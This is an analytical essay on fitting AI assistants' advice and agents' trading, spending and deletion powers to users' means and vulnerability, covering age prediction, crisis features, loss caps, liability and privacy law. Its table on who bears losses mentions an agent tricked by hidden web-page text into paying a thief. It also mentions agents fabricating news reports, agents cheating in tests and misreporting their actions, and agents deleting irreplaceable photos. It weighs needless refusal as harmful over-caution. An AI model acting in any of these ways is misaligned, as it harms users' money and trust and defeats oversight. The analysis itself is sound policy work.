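| Change the advice because of an earlier chat | He gets the right advice without having to repeat himself | He may get advice meant for someone else |

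The risk of getting a fact about the user wrong is substantial. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 46–64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were clearly about the user's own health. If Ben once asked about insulin for his wife, an assistant could wrongly record him as diabetic. The assistant should tell him which fact it is relying on so that he can correct it.

Refusal is the worst option in both columns. It does the most damage to people with nowhere else to ask, a real concern where doctors are scarce. Wang and colleagues add that refusing every question about food or exercise would treat ordinary concerns as signs of illness. But refusal makes sense when the information itself would do the harm and has no safer version. If someone with an eating disorder asks how to hide weight loss from a doctor, an assistant should not explain how, but it can still talk with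 them about why they dread the appointment.

A warning is the best default when the assistant knows nothing about the user and only one or two conditions would make the advice dangerous, because it also protects people who would never disclose those conditions. When there are a dozen possible conditions, most people won't read the whole list, so a question works better. Asking is worthwhile when the answer would change the advice and a mistake would be serious. If the assistant asks about a user's medication but would give the same advice regardless, it collects private information without improving the advice.

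Changing the advice has the most direct support from these studies. Wang and colleagues found that models gave safer answers after users disclosed personal details, and almost never refused to answer. But this approach depends on facts about the user that are true, current and relevant, and the same study found that the models also reacted to body size and race.

A system can combine these responses. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety filter that builds a user profile from the chat history and then chooses among allowing a request, allowing it with safeguards, refusing with an alternative, and refusing outright. This range is better than a choice between yes and no. However, the filter bases its decision on a single risk score from 0 to 100, which merges its estimates of several kinds of harm. British regulators criticized advisers' risk-profiling tools for the same kind of blending.

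### What happens when an adult is in distress

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize direct and indirect signs that someone may be at risk. It says it aims to encourage people in such conversations to seek real-world help.

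OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, added in May 2026, that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify in a crisis. Automated systems look for signs of danger, and trained staff then review the conversation. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI aims to finish this review in less than an hour. If the reviewers see an acute risk, the contact receives an email, text message or app notification.

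The message says only that the user discussed self-harm in a potentially concerning way, and encourages the contact to get in touch. It doesn't include any of the conversation. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. The feature is limited to personal accounts and people aged 18 or over.

The arrangement is much like naming a trusted contact at an American broker. Ben could name his sister, and she might hear that he was in danger, but she couldn't read his messages or stop him from using ChatGPT. This mostly answers the objection that the arrangement is paternalistic, because Ben agreed to it in advance, presumably at a calmer time.

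The human review is also a sensible precaution, because a false alarm could reveal something very private to a relative, even without a transcript. A novelist or a nurse may discuss suicide for reasons unrelated to their own safety. But the review means that strangers read some of a person's most sensitive conversations, and it can add an hour's delay, which is long in an emergency.

The larger weakness is that the feature protects only users who have set it up, which NPR reported may be difficult for someone already in crisis. OpenAI could reach more people by offering the choice when they open an account, as brokers do. The feature would still not help users who have nobody to name, and isolation was one of the problems that made a client highly vulnerable in Kempermann and colleagues' study.

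## Should an agent's power to spend, trade or delete depend on the user's means?

A user can ignore bad advice, but an agent with permission to trade can lose the user's money before the user has read anything. In 2026, several American financial companies began letting customers' agents trade.

### What agents can now do with customers' accounts

In May, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform. One new service lets an agent trade for the customer, and another lets it shop with a virtual credit card. Robinhood has about 27 million funded customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Its 2021 settlement with FINRA partly concerned the software that approved customers for options trading.

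The trading service offered only shares at first. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported that options soon followed and that cryptocurrency was next. Public, another broker, had started a similar service in March, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced one in June.

Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account. The agent can trade only with money the customer has put there, so if Ana deposits $500, an agent that buys shares can't lose her other $2,500. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. For the credit card, the customer sets a spending limit and can choose to approve every purchase. Customers also get an alert after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

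None of these limits depends on the customer's means. To open an agent's account, a customer needs an existing Robinhood account in good standing and has to complete some setup steps, which both Ana and Ben could do. (Options trading would still require the separate approval under FINRA's Rule 2360.)

Robinhood's default for approving trades depends on where the agent comes from. Customers can now also set up agents inside Robinhood's own app, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that these ask for approval of each trade by default. With an outside agent, according to Finder, the customer decides whether to require a preview of each order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. The default safeguard is therefore weaker for outside agents, which Robinhood knows less about.

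Robinhood has advertised agents that research and trade continuously, which it describes as "coming soon". Few customers will want to approve every trade an agent makes through the night, so many will probably turn approvals off.

A strict limit at one company may also achieve little if another company offers a way around it. Anthropic's personal finance feature doesn't let Claude move or invest money. But Robinhood publishes instructions for connecting Claude to its platform, where Claude can trade.

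### Who has a duty to Ana if she brings the agent?

Robinhood tells customers it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit their agents. It also says it is "not responsible for losses resulting from agent-generated decisions" and that customers assume all the risk of their agents' orders.

This description matters legally because Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. If Ana's own agent picks an option and Robinhood only carries out the order, Robinhood has a good argument that it recommended nothing. FINRA's limit on excessive trading might not help her either, since it also depends on a recommendation. A human broker choosing the trade for her would have had to consider her savings, but the agent's developer may be neither a broker nor a registered adviser, so possibly nobody has a duty to ask whether the trade suits her.

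Robinhood's argument is weaker for the agents in its own app. The company advertises them as ready to scan the market, review the customer's portfolio and trade. A broker that supplies the agent and its tools is closer to choosing the trades, although the customer still picks the AI model and the strategy.

In a June letter led by Foster and Sherman (2026), seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding and order size. They requested answers by July 31. The SEC does not appear to have published a reply, so the legal position remains unclear.

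Foster and Sherman also worried that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once. Limits based on each user's savings would do little about this, because millions of small orders can move a price as much as a few large ones.

FINRA has concentrated on brokers' own use of agents. In its report on the risks it sees for 2027, it suggests that firms give their agents narrow access to systems, log what they do, and make clear who can shut them down. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. In its previous report, FINRA warned that agents might go beyond what their users intended, as Business Wire noted.

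These are suggestions about firms' internal use, so they don't prohibit Robinhood's service. But it is awkward that an ordinary customer can let an agent trade unsupervised when FINRA thinks a brokerage with a compliance department should consider keeping its agents away from trades.

British regulators are at an earlier stage. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change consumer finance, and his report, *The Mills Review* (2026), cites Robinhood's service as an example of what is coming. It describes a spectrum of autonomy that runs from using AI as a tool, to approving actions the AI has prepared, to only watching while the AI acts within agreed limits.

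Mills recommends that the FCA consider setting minimum conditions for consumers' agents. Each agent would have a checkable mandate stating what it may do, within what limits, and how the consumer can withdraw permission. He also wants clearer rules on who is liable, and warns that a consumer's one-time consent may not be enough when an agent keeps acting for months.

In the review's survey of 5,026 UK adults, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that recommended financial actions, 30% AI that acted after asking permission each time, and 20% AI that acted alone within preset goals. Only about two in five knew what protection they would have if they used a general-purpose chatbot for financial advice, so many people may let agents act without realising that they could have nobody to complain to.

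The FCA has not yet adopted these ideas as rules. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regulator will first review which AI services fall under its remit, within three to six months of the report's publication in July.

### What would a cap based on savings look like?

Suppose an AI company wanted to fit an agent's powers to its user's means anyway. It could set aside three months of essential spending and let the agent risk a fixed share of what is left:

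cap = *s* × max(0, *L* − 3*E*)

Here *L* is the user's liquid savings, meaning cash and anything they could quickly turn into cash, *E* is their essential spending per month, and *s* is the share. With a share of 5%:

- Ana has $3,000 and spends $1,500 a month. Three months' spending is $4,500, more than she has, so her cap is zero.
- Ben has $300,000 and spends $4,000 a month. His cap is 5% × ($300,000 − $12,000) = $14,400.

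This rule protects rent and food money first, and users can check the calculation. It also doesn't require anyone to guess how much an extra dollar matters to each person.

However, the cap is very strict for people with low savings. At her current spending, Ana would need $5,500 in savings before her agent could risk $50, and $44,500 before it could make the $2,000 options trade. Fifty dollars is less than 2% of her savings, and it is hard to see why an assistant should stop her from risking it for fun.

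The company could fix this by allowing everyone a small minimum, but it would have to choose the period carefully. A minimum of $50 a month adds up to $600 a year, or a fifth of Ana's savings, while $50 a year would let her gamble without putting much of her rent at risk.

The cap should also be limited to money the agent puts at risk. If it covered all spending, Ana's agent couldn't buy her groceries or pay her electricity bill.

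#### What the account balance leaves out

Debts are the most dangerous omission. Suppose Ben owes $290,000 next month to a lender whose account he has not linked. After repaying it, he would have $10,000, less than three months' spending, so his cap should be zero. The agent would still see $300,000 and could risk up to $14,400.

Sharing finances can make a user's cap too low or too high. If Ana lives with a partner who has $60,000 and pays most of the rent, her cap is too low. If Ben keeps his money in a joint account with his sister, and each of them has an agent that applies the cap to the whole balance, the two agents could together risk $28,800 of the same savings. The same could happen if Ben used two assistants from different companies.

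The formula also leaves out future income, and the numbers in it are arbitrary. If the company set aside one month of spending instead of three, Ana's cap would rise from zero to $75. American regulators had a similar problem with the 43% mortgage threshold, which was easy to calculate but turned out to be only weakly linked to default.

#### One action or many?

A cap on each action would hardly limit an agent that can act repeatedly. If Ben's agent could risk $14,400 on every trade, losing the full amount 20 times would use up the $288,000 above his reserve. Recalculating the cap after each loss would slow the losses, but not by enough. After *n* trades that each lost the full capped amount, 0.95ⁿ of the money above the reserve would remain, so 14 in a row would still cost him about $147,500, more than half of it.

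The cap therefore has to apply to everything the agent does over a period, such as a year. Before each trade, the agent would add up three amounts: its losses so far, the most it could still lose on its current investments, and the most it could lose on the new trade. The total must not exceed the cap. If Ben's agent has lost $9,000 this year and holds options that cost $3,000, it can risk another $2,400.

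A limit on losses has to count fees too. In the earlier example of quantitative suitability, the weekly trades cost $2,080 a year in fees and price gaps, even if the options broke even. A limit that counted only losing trades would miss most of this.

A separate account like Robinhood's handles repeated trades more simply. If Ana puts in $500 and the agent only buys shares or options, it can lose at most $500, however many trades it makes, unless she decides to add more money. A monthly limit on a credit card is much looser because it resets each month. At $500 a month, an agent could spend $6,000 in a year, which is twice Ana's savings, and all of it would be borrowed.

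### Which limits need no facts about the user?

A company could start every agent with a low limit on total losses, such as $200, and let the user raise it. That is about 7% of Ana's savings and 0.07% of Ben's. Ben could raise the limit in a minute, and the company would never have to learn what either of them owned.

Low defaults mainly help people who haven't thought about the risk. They do little for someone determined to take it, since Ana can change the setting as easily as Ben. But when she raises the limit, it is natural to ask whether she could still pay next month's rent, and to explain what the agent could do with the extra money.

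A limit that the user chooses has a different advantage. Ana knows about her partner's savings, the money she owes her brother, and how she would feel after losing $500, none of which a linked account would show. She can take all of this into account without telling anyone.

Some people will choose badly. Mills classed 19% of UK adults as confident and uncritical users of AI, and another 7% as lacking confidence but still relatively trusting of its answers. People in both groups might give an agent too much money. The company could prevent the worst decisions by letting users lower a limit immediately but making them wait a day to raise it. Someone who has just lost $500 and wants to win it back would then have a day to reconsider.

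Delays are also useful before an action that nobody can undo. If Ben tells an agent to clear space on his phone and it deletes the only photographs of his late wife, his $300,000 can't replace them, and no limit based on savings would have helped him. The agent could instead move the photographs to a folder that it empties after 30 days, which would barely inconvenience Ben and would protect Ana equally well.

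The same approach works for a large payment to a new recipient, since a day's delay would cause few legitimate payments to fail. It works badly for trades. If share prices are falling and Ana tells her agent to sell, a day's wait could increase her loss. A limit on the total sum traded is a better safeguard.

### Who should pay when the agent gets it wrong?

These limits reduce losses, but the user still bears them. Another option is to make the company that supplied the agent pay for the agent's errors. This requires separating losses caused by the user's choices from those caused by the agent.

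Suppose Ana asks for one option contract costing $200, and the agent buys ten for $2,000. All ten expire worthless. Ana chose to risk $200 and should bear that loss, but the agent caused the other $1,800. The company should pay for any loss that a competent agent following the same instruction would have avoided.

| What happened | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Ana names a contract and a price, and it expires worthless | Ana |
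| The agent buys ten contracts instead of one | Ana for one contract, the company for nine |
| Told to "keep trading", the agent makes sensible trades that lose money | Ana, if the company explained the risk and she accepted it |
| Told to "keep trading", the agent relies on a news report that it made up | The company |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a thief | The company, if nobody can recover the money |

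"Keep trading" produces the hardest cases, because Ana left the choice of trades to the agent. A trade can lose money without being a mistake, so whoever settles a dispute would need to look at the information the agent had at the time, much as a regulator does when judging a human adviser. The records may already exist. Robinhood says its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, although under its terms the customer still bears the losses.

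Users might also abuse the arrangement. If Ana notices that the agent has bought ten contracts, she could wait to see whether they rise, then keep the profit or demand her money back. The company could mostly prevent this by giving her a day to object after she receives an alert about the trade, after which it would treat the trade as her own.

Compensation need not be expensive if errors are rare. If an agent makes one error in every 1,000 trades and the average error costs $500, compensation averages 50 cents a trade, or $26 a year for a user who trades weekly. A company can easily spread that cost across its users, whereas Ana would have to bear the full cost of an error herself.

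If the company pays for the agent's mistakes, Ana loses little more from them than Ben does. This largely removes the case for giving an agent less discretion over her money on the grounds that its mistakes would hurt her more. The company also gains a strong reason to prevent errors and to set limits according to the sum at stake, so it would worry more about an agent with $14,400 of Ben's money than one with $500 of Ana's.

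Repayment only works if it is quick. The steelworkers who received bad pension advice in 2017 waited years for compensation, but Ana could lose her flat in a month. For small sums, the company could repay her immediately and investigate afterwards.

Mills expects more consumers to build their own agents, and someone who downloads a free model and writes its instructions may have no company to claim compensation from. A separate account with a small balance protects those users better. Money also can't replace Ben's photographs, so compensation works much better for trading and spending than for deletion.

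### Should permissions follow the agent's record?

If the main worry is that an agent will make mistakes, a company can measure how often it makes them. The company could then give the agent more power as its record improved, whoever the user was.

Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only in stages. The system could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions afterward for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

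The amount of supervision would then depend on how many patients the system had treated, not on a patient's wealth or ability to cope with a bad prescription. The short list would also limit the harm an error could do while the system was still building its record.

A trading agent could progress in the same way. At first, the user or a trained reviewer would approve every trade, and the agent could buy only small amounts of ordinary shares and funds. After enough trades without an error, the agent could trade without prior approval, and the user or reviewer would check its decisions later. Permission to trade options would come last, if at all.

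If reviewers check 100 independent decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An agent with that error rate that traded weekly would have a 79% chance of making at least one mistake in a year. After 500 decisions without an error, the highest plausible rate falls to about 0.6%, which would still mean a 27% chance of a mistake within a year. So even 500 good trades would not justify giving an agent control of all of someone's savings.

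An agent's honesty matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose testers gave two agents the same tasks, and one cheated in 1% of runs while the other cheated in 50%.

An agent that often cheats in tests is a poor candidate for unsupervised trading, because it may also misreport what it has done. An agent that doesn't cheat can still lose a customer's money by misreading an expiry date. A broker could find out how often an agent cheats without asking Ana anything about herself. Robinhood's instructions cover Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and its standard conditions for opening an account are the same for all three.

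A good record can become out of date. Developers update their models often, so an agent that traded well in March may run on a different model by June. After a major update, the agent should move back a stage until reviewers have checked some of its new decisions. A record can also mislead if the agent earned it on easy work. Five hundred correct purchases of an index fund are little evidence of how it would handle options.

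The agent's reliability also doesn't determine how much Ana should risk on a trade she chooses. Even if the agent never made a mistake and bought exactly the contract she named, she could lose all $2,000. Her savings are relevant to how much she should risk, and the agent should tell her what share of them she could lose. But it doesn't need to know her savings to limit the damage from its own errors. That damage depends on how reliable the agent is, how much money it controls and who pays when it fails.

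## What would an assistant have to know about its user, and what does collecting it risk?

An AI company can limit the damage from its agent's own errors without learning what Ana owns. But an assistant can't warn her that a trade risks two thirds of her savings unless it knows how much she has saved, and it can't give Ben safe advice about fasting unless it knows whether he takes insulin. Some of the personal facts needed for this kind of tailoring stay true much longer than others.

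| Fact | What an assistant might use it for | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Working out how much of them a trade puts at risk | Days, since one rent payment can change the balance |
| Debts | Checking whether the savings are really spare | About a month, or at once if the user takes out a loan |
| Dependents | Noticing that someone else would bear a loss | Usually years, but a birth or separation changes it overnight |
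| Health | Avoiding dangerous advice on food, drugs or exercise | Years for diabetes, days for an infection |
| Cognitive state | Checking that the user understands a decision | Months or years for dementia, hours for drunkenness |
| Present distress | Offering help, or pausing before a large payment | Hours, sometimes minutes |
| Age | Applying protections for teenagers | Never, if the company has the date of birth |

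The facts that matter most in an emergency tend to go out of date fastest. If Ben mentions that his wife has just died, an assistant might reasonably ask a question before it moves all his money. If it is still asking two years later because of an old note in his profile, it is only getting in his way. He may not know the note exists, in which case he can't ask anyone to remove it.

### Four ways to find out

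Asking the user is the easiest method and the most open, because the user knows what the assistant has learned and can decline to answer. People may give whatever answer gets them access, as applicants for options trading did at Robinhood and Webull. They have much less reason to lie when the answer only changes the advice they get. Ben gains nothing by hiding that he takes insulin from an assistant that will help him plan his meals either way.

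An assistant can also infer facts from ordinary conversation, often more than the user realizes. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 240 people seeking emotional support from a chatbot. Each character had a profile of 21 facts drawn from a US health survey, and instructions to treat personal information as private. Another model then read each conversation and recovered 33–41% of the profile, or about seven to nine facts. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and short conversations were not much safer than long ones.

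The model's first guess about a fact was right 76.5% of the time. If it guessed eight facts about someone, it would get about two wrong on average. An AI model wrote the conversations, so they may contain clearer clues than real people leave, although they revealed about as much overall as real counseling transcripts.

Inference works worst near a threshold, where an error is most likely to change what the user can do. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, and asked the chatbots to guess the user's age. In ongoing conversations, the chatbots recognized that the user was under 13 in 99% of cases after the user stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. After six hints, such as homework questions and favorite television shows, they recognized the five-year-old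 in 10 of 15 tests but the 11-year-old in only one of 15. An assistant that guessed at savings could probably tell a millionaire from someone who is penniless, but not someone just above a threshold from someone just below it.

Documents are harder to fake. A passport proves someone's age, and a bank statement shows what was in one account on one day. But no document shows whether someone is calm this evening, and a doctor's letter that proves Ben has diabetes may also reveal other things about him. People without a passport, a bank account or a regular doctor would have trouble providing such proof, and many of them are vulnerable.

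Banks and credit agencies can supply recent figures without any paperwork from the user. But credit checks like those in the British gambling pilot would not show Ana's savings. A linked bank account would, but it would also show any payments to a pharmacy, a therapist or a divorce lawyer, so a company that needed only one figure could learn a good deal about her private life.

### How ChatGPT estimates its users' ages

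Age should be the easiest of these facts to establish, since everyone has one date of birth and most adults have a document that shows it. OpenAI's attempt to estimate its users' ages therefore shows how well a company can detect such facts in what should be the easiest case.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the system uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. The system can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

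If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched in August. This version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it shows these accounts no ads. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), parents who link their own account can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

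When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version, so some adults have to prove their age to get out of it. They can do this by sending a live selfie or a photo of a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which may ask for both in Italy. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified a user, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

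Some adults don't want to send a selfie to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put adults, including paying subscribers, in its teen version. One user said they would sooner cancel their subscription than send a selfie. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often.

#### How accurate is it?

OpenAI gave no accuracy figure when it launched the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system "at times" classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would leave about 12 million of them without the teen protections.

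The Decoder gave no figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors, an error that matters just as much. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose 900 million are adults and the system correctly identifies 88 million minors. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the adults, 9 million adults end up in the teen version and hold about one in 11 of its accounts. If it flags 5%, they hold about a third. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

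An independent test found that the system could miss obvious signs of a user's age. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The messages were about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

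ChatGPT therefore used the stated age to write its answer, but OpenAI's system did not use it to change the account, much as Webull's software did not act on the ages it had on file. Several accounts over one week aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and the system might have changed the accounts later. Adults pretending to be 13 may also use ChatGPT differently from real 13-year-olds. Still, a plain statement of age is about the strongest evidence of a user's age that a chat can contain.

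The earlier audit of five chatbots had a similar result for younger children. In 720 tests, no chatbot blocked a user after estimating that they were under 13, although the companies' policies generally bar children that young. The researchers used no accounts, so the companies had less information about the user than usual. But the technology was not the obstacle. The researchers also built a prototype from one of Google's models and told it to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13, and it did so in 59 of 60 tests in which the user stated an age or gave an equivalent fact.

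Identifying teenage users is only worthwhile if the teen version protects them better, and the evidence is mixed. Common Sense Media took 201 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis referral, and sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the teen version launched in August. The share of answers that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime, so the teen version may not have caused either change.

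An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can also prove their age to Persona in a minute, which isn't possible with the other facts. Ben, for example, has no document he could send to show that he is no longer overwhelmed by grief.

### Whom would a vulnerability detector flag?

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are vulnerable in a way that matters for some permission, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

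| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 people, of whom 95, or 70%, are not vulnerable. It also misses 10 who are. People who are not vulnerable outnumber those who are by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant does after a flag. If it adds a one-sentence warning, 95 people spend a few seconds reading it needlessly, and 40 may avoid a serious loss. If it removes a permission, more than two people lose it needlessly for each person the removal might protect.

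The problem is much worse for rarer conditions. Roughly one ChatGPT user in 1,000 discusses suicide or self-harm in a given week. A detector with the same error rates would raise about 125 false alarms for every person it correctly identified. At OpenAI, trained staff review a conversation before the company alerts a user's trusted contact, and the number of false alarms is a good reason to do so.

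A broader definition of vulnerability makes the flags more accurate but less useful. The FCA's four drivers of vulnerability cover 49% of UK adults. Among 1,000 UK adults, the same detector would flag 443, and 88% of the flags would be correct. But a company that restricted 443 of every 1,000 users would be doing very little to tailor its product.

Errors can also accumulate. OpenAI's age predictions can change over time, and a company that tracked vulnerability would have to update its estimates even more often. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 10% of the users who weren't vulnerable each month, 72% of them would be flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but some would be flagged almost every month.

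Those people would come disproportionately from certain groups. TechRadar suggested that late-night use might make an adult look like a teenager, which would disadvantage nurses and bakers who work at night. When the prototype in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* had only one hint about the user's age, it ended the chat in six of 72 tests. All six involved the simulated five-year-old, whose misspelled messages increased the prototype's confidence that the user was young. An adult who is learning English or has a learning disability might write in a similar way.

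A company can reduce false flags by asking users before it acts. Suppose the assistant asks all 135 flagged users a question, and the answers correctly confirm 90% of the vulnerable people and wrongly confirm 10% of the others. Then 36 vulnerable people and about 10 others remain flagged, so nearly 80% of the flags are right. But the company would miss four more vulnerable people, and the calculation assumes that users answer honestly.

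### What goes wrong once a company collects the facts

Users will answer less honestly if honest answers limit what the assistant will do for them. If Ben finds that mentioning his wife's death makes his assistant refuse to trade, he will stop mentioning it, and others will learn from friends to do the same. The assistant then can't use the fact for anything else, including giving the kind of better advice that people in earlier tests got when they disclosed their circumstances. The people who still tell the truth will mostly be those who don't know the rule, so the limits would mainly restrict the least informed users, while the most determined would avoid them.

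Users have little reason to hide information about themselves when disclosing it gets them extra help. Ana has no reason to hide her low savings from an assistant that responds by looking for lower fees or explaining a trade more carefully.

Stored facts can also leak. In 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had breached a company that handled its customer service and might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. Deleting images within seven days, as Persona does for ChatGPT, is a good defense against such leaks.

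But an assistant that keeps using a vulnerability profile can't delete it that quickly. In Finland, someone stole the therapy records of tens of thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics, and in 2020 started demanding money from the patients themselves. If someone stole Ben's psychiatric history, he couldn't replace it the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. A one-page profile of his weaknesses would be even more convenient for a blackmailer than his raw conversations.

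The company that holds the profile may also use it for marketing. Someone who is lonely, short of money or awake at 3 a.m. is easier to persuade, and a system built to find such people to protect them could find them just as well for an advertiser. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered BetterHelp, an online counseling service, to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised to keep health information private and then shared users' data with companies such as Facebook for advertising.

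OpenAI's help pages say it won't show ads to teenagers, but Common Sense Media found no such promise in the company's privacy and legal documents. It also found that the setting for personalized ads was on by default in the teen accounts it had created. Any teenager the system misclassifies as an adult can also see ads. The best safeguard would be a binding rule against using facts collected for protection to choose ads, set prices or encourage people to use the product more. Britain's gambling regulator plans a similar ban for its credit checks.

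### What the law allows in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned the worst of these uses since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

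An assistant that detected Ana's shortage of money could well break this rule by using it to push her into trading options, but not by using it to warn her. Because the rule requires significant harm, it would not stop a company from using people's weaknesses to sell each of them a slightly overpriced subscription.

European data protection law puts health information in a special category that companies may use only under extra conditions, such as the user's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the category includes data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A company therefore can't easily avoid the rule by inferring Ben's depression instead of asking him about it. Savings aren't in the category, so the law makes it easier to tailor permissions to Ana's bank balance than to Ben's health.

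The same law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Declining to answer one question probably doesn't have a significant enough effect, but cutting off a person's ability to pay or borrow may. DRCF's *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025) gives informal advice from a group of British regulators. In it, the data protection regulator warned that the restriction might also cover AI tools that encourage people to take out loans or choose financial products. Britain has since relaxed the restriction for decisions that don't rely on health or other sensitive data.

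Discrimination law adds limits that vary by country. Britain's Equality Act can allow different treatment by age, as with the slots limits, but a service can't justify treating someone worse simply because they are disabled. It must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A British company that refused to let its agent trade for anyone with a dementia diagnosis would take a serious legal risk, whereas giving those users clearer explanations might be part of its duty to make adjustments. EU directives on age and disability discrimination mainly cover employment, so national laws set the rules for consumer services. American law requires businesses open to the public to accommodate disabled customers, but courts disagree about how far this applies online. The United States has no general federal ban on age discrimination in consumer services, although it has one for lending.

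#### Age checks for chatbots

The main American law on children's privacy, COPPA, requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to those with "actual knowledge" that a user is a child, which gives general-purpose services a reason not to find out their users' ages. The five-chatbot audit recommends that lawmakers make clear that a child who states their age in a chat has given the company actual knowledge.

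California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has the same weakness. It requires extra protections, such as reminders to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors, but it doesn't require operators to check users' ages. In March, Congress was considering a much stricter bill, the GUARD Act. According to *OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns* (2026), the bill would ban minors from companion chatbots and require age verification.

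Other countries already require age checks for some content. Since July 2025, Britain has required "highly effective" age checks on services that allow pornographic images or video, including AI tools that generate them. In March 2026, Australian industry codes extended age checks to companion chatbots capable of sexual conversations.

Any law of this kind requires information mostly from people it isn't meant to protect. If a tenth of ChatGPT's users are under 18, nine adults would have to prove their age for every minor the check could stop. That may be reasonable for keeping children out of sexual conversations, but it would be a lot to ask for access to a homework helper.

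### How little information would be enough?

A company can offer some protections to everyone without recording anything. The British regulators considered a business that provided dyslexia-friendly formatting. If it recorded that a user had dyslexia, it would be handling health data and would need to meet a special legal condition. It could avoid this by offering the formatting to anyone who wanted it. An assistant could offer plainer language, slower explanations and spending limits in the same way, so Ben could ask for a step-by-step account of his options without saying why he needs it.

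Developers can also improve an assistant's answers for everyone without profiling users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Someone in distress benefits from this as soon as they describe how they feel, even on a new account.

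Users can choose stronger protections for themselves. When a ChatGPT user turns 18, the teen protections end by default. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that adults can then switch on a setting that reduces sensitive content, though it doesn't restore all the teen protections. This respects the user's judgment and avoids the 95 false flags, but few people may use it. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. A company could get more people to decide by asking each new user once, in plain words, which protections they want.

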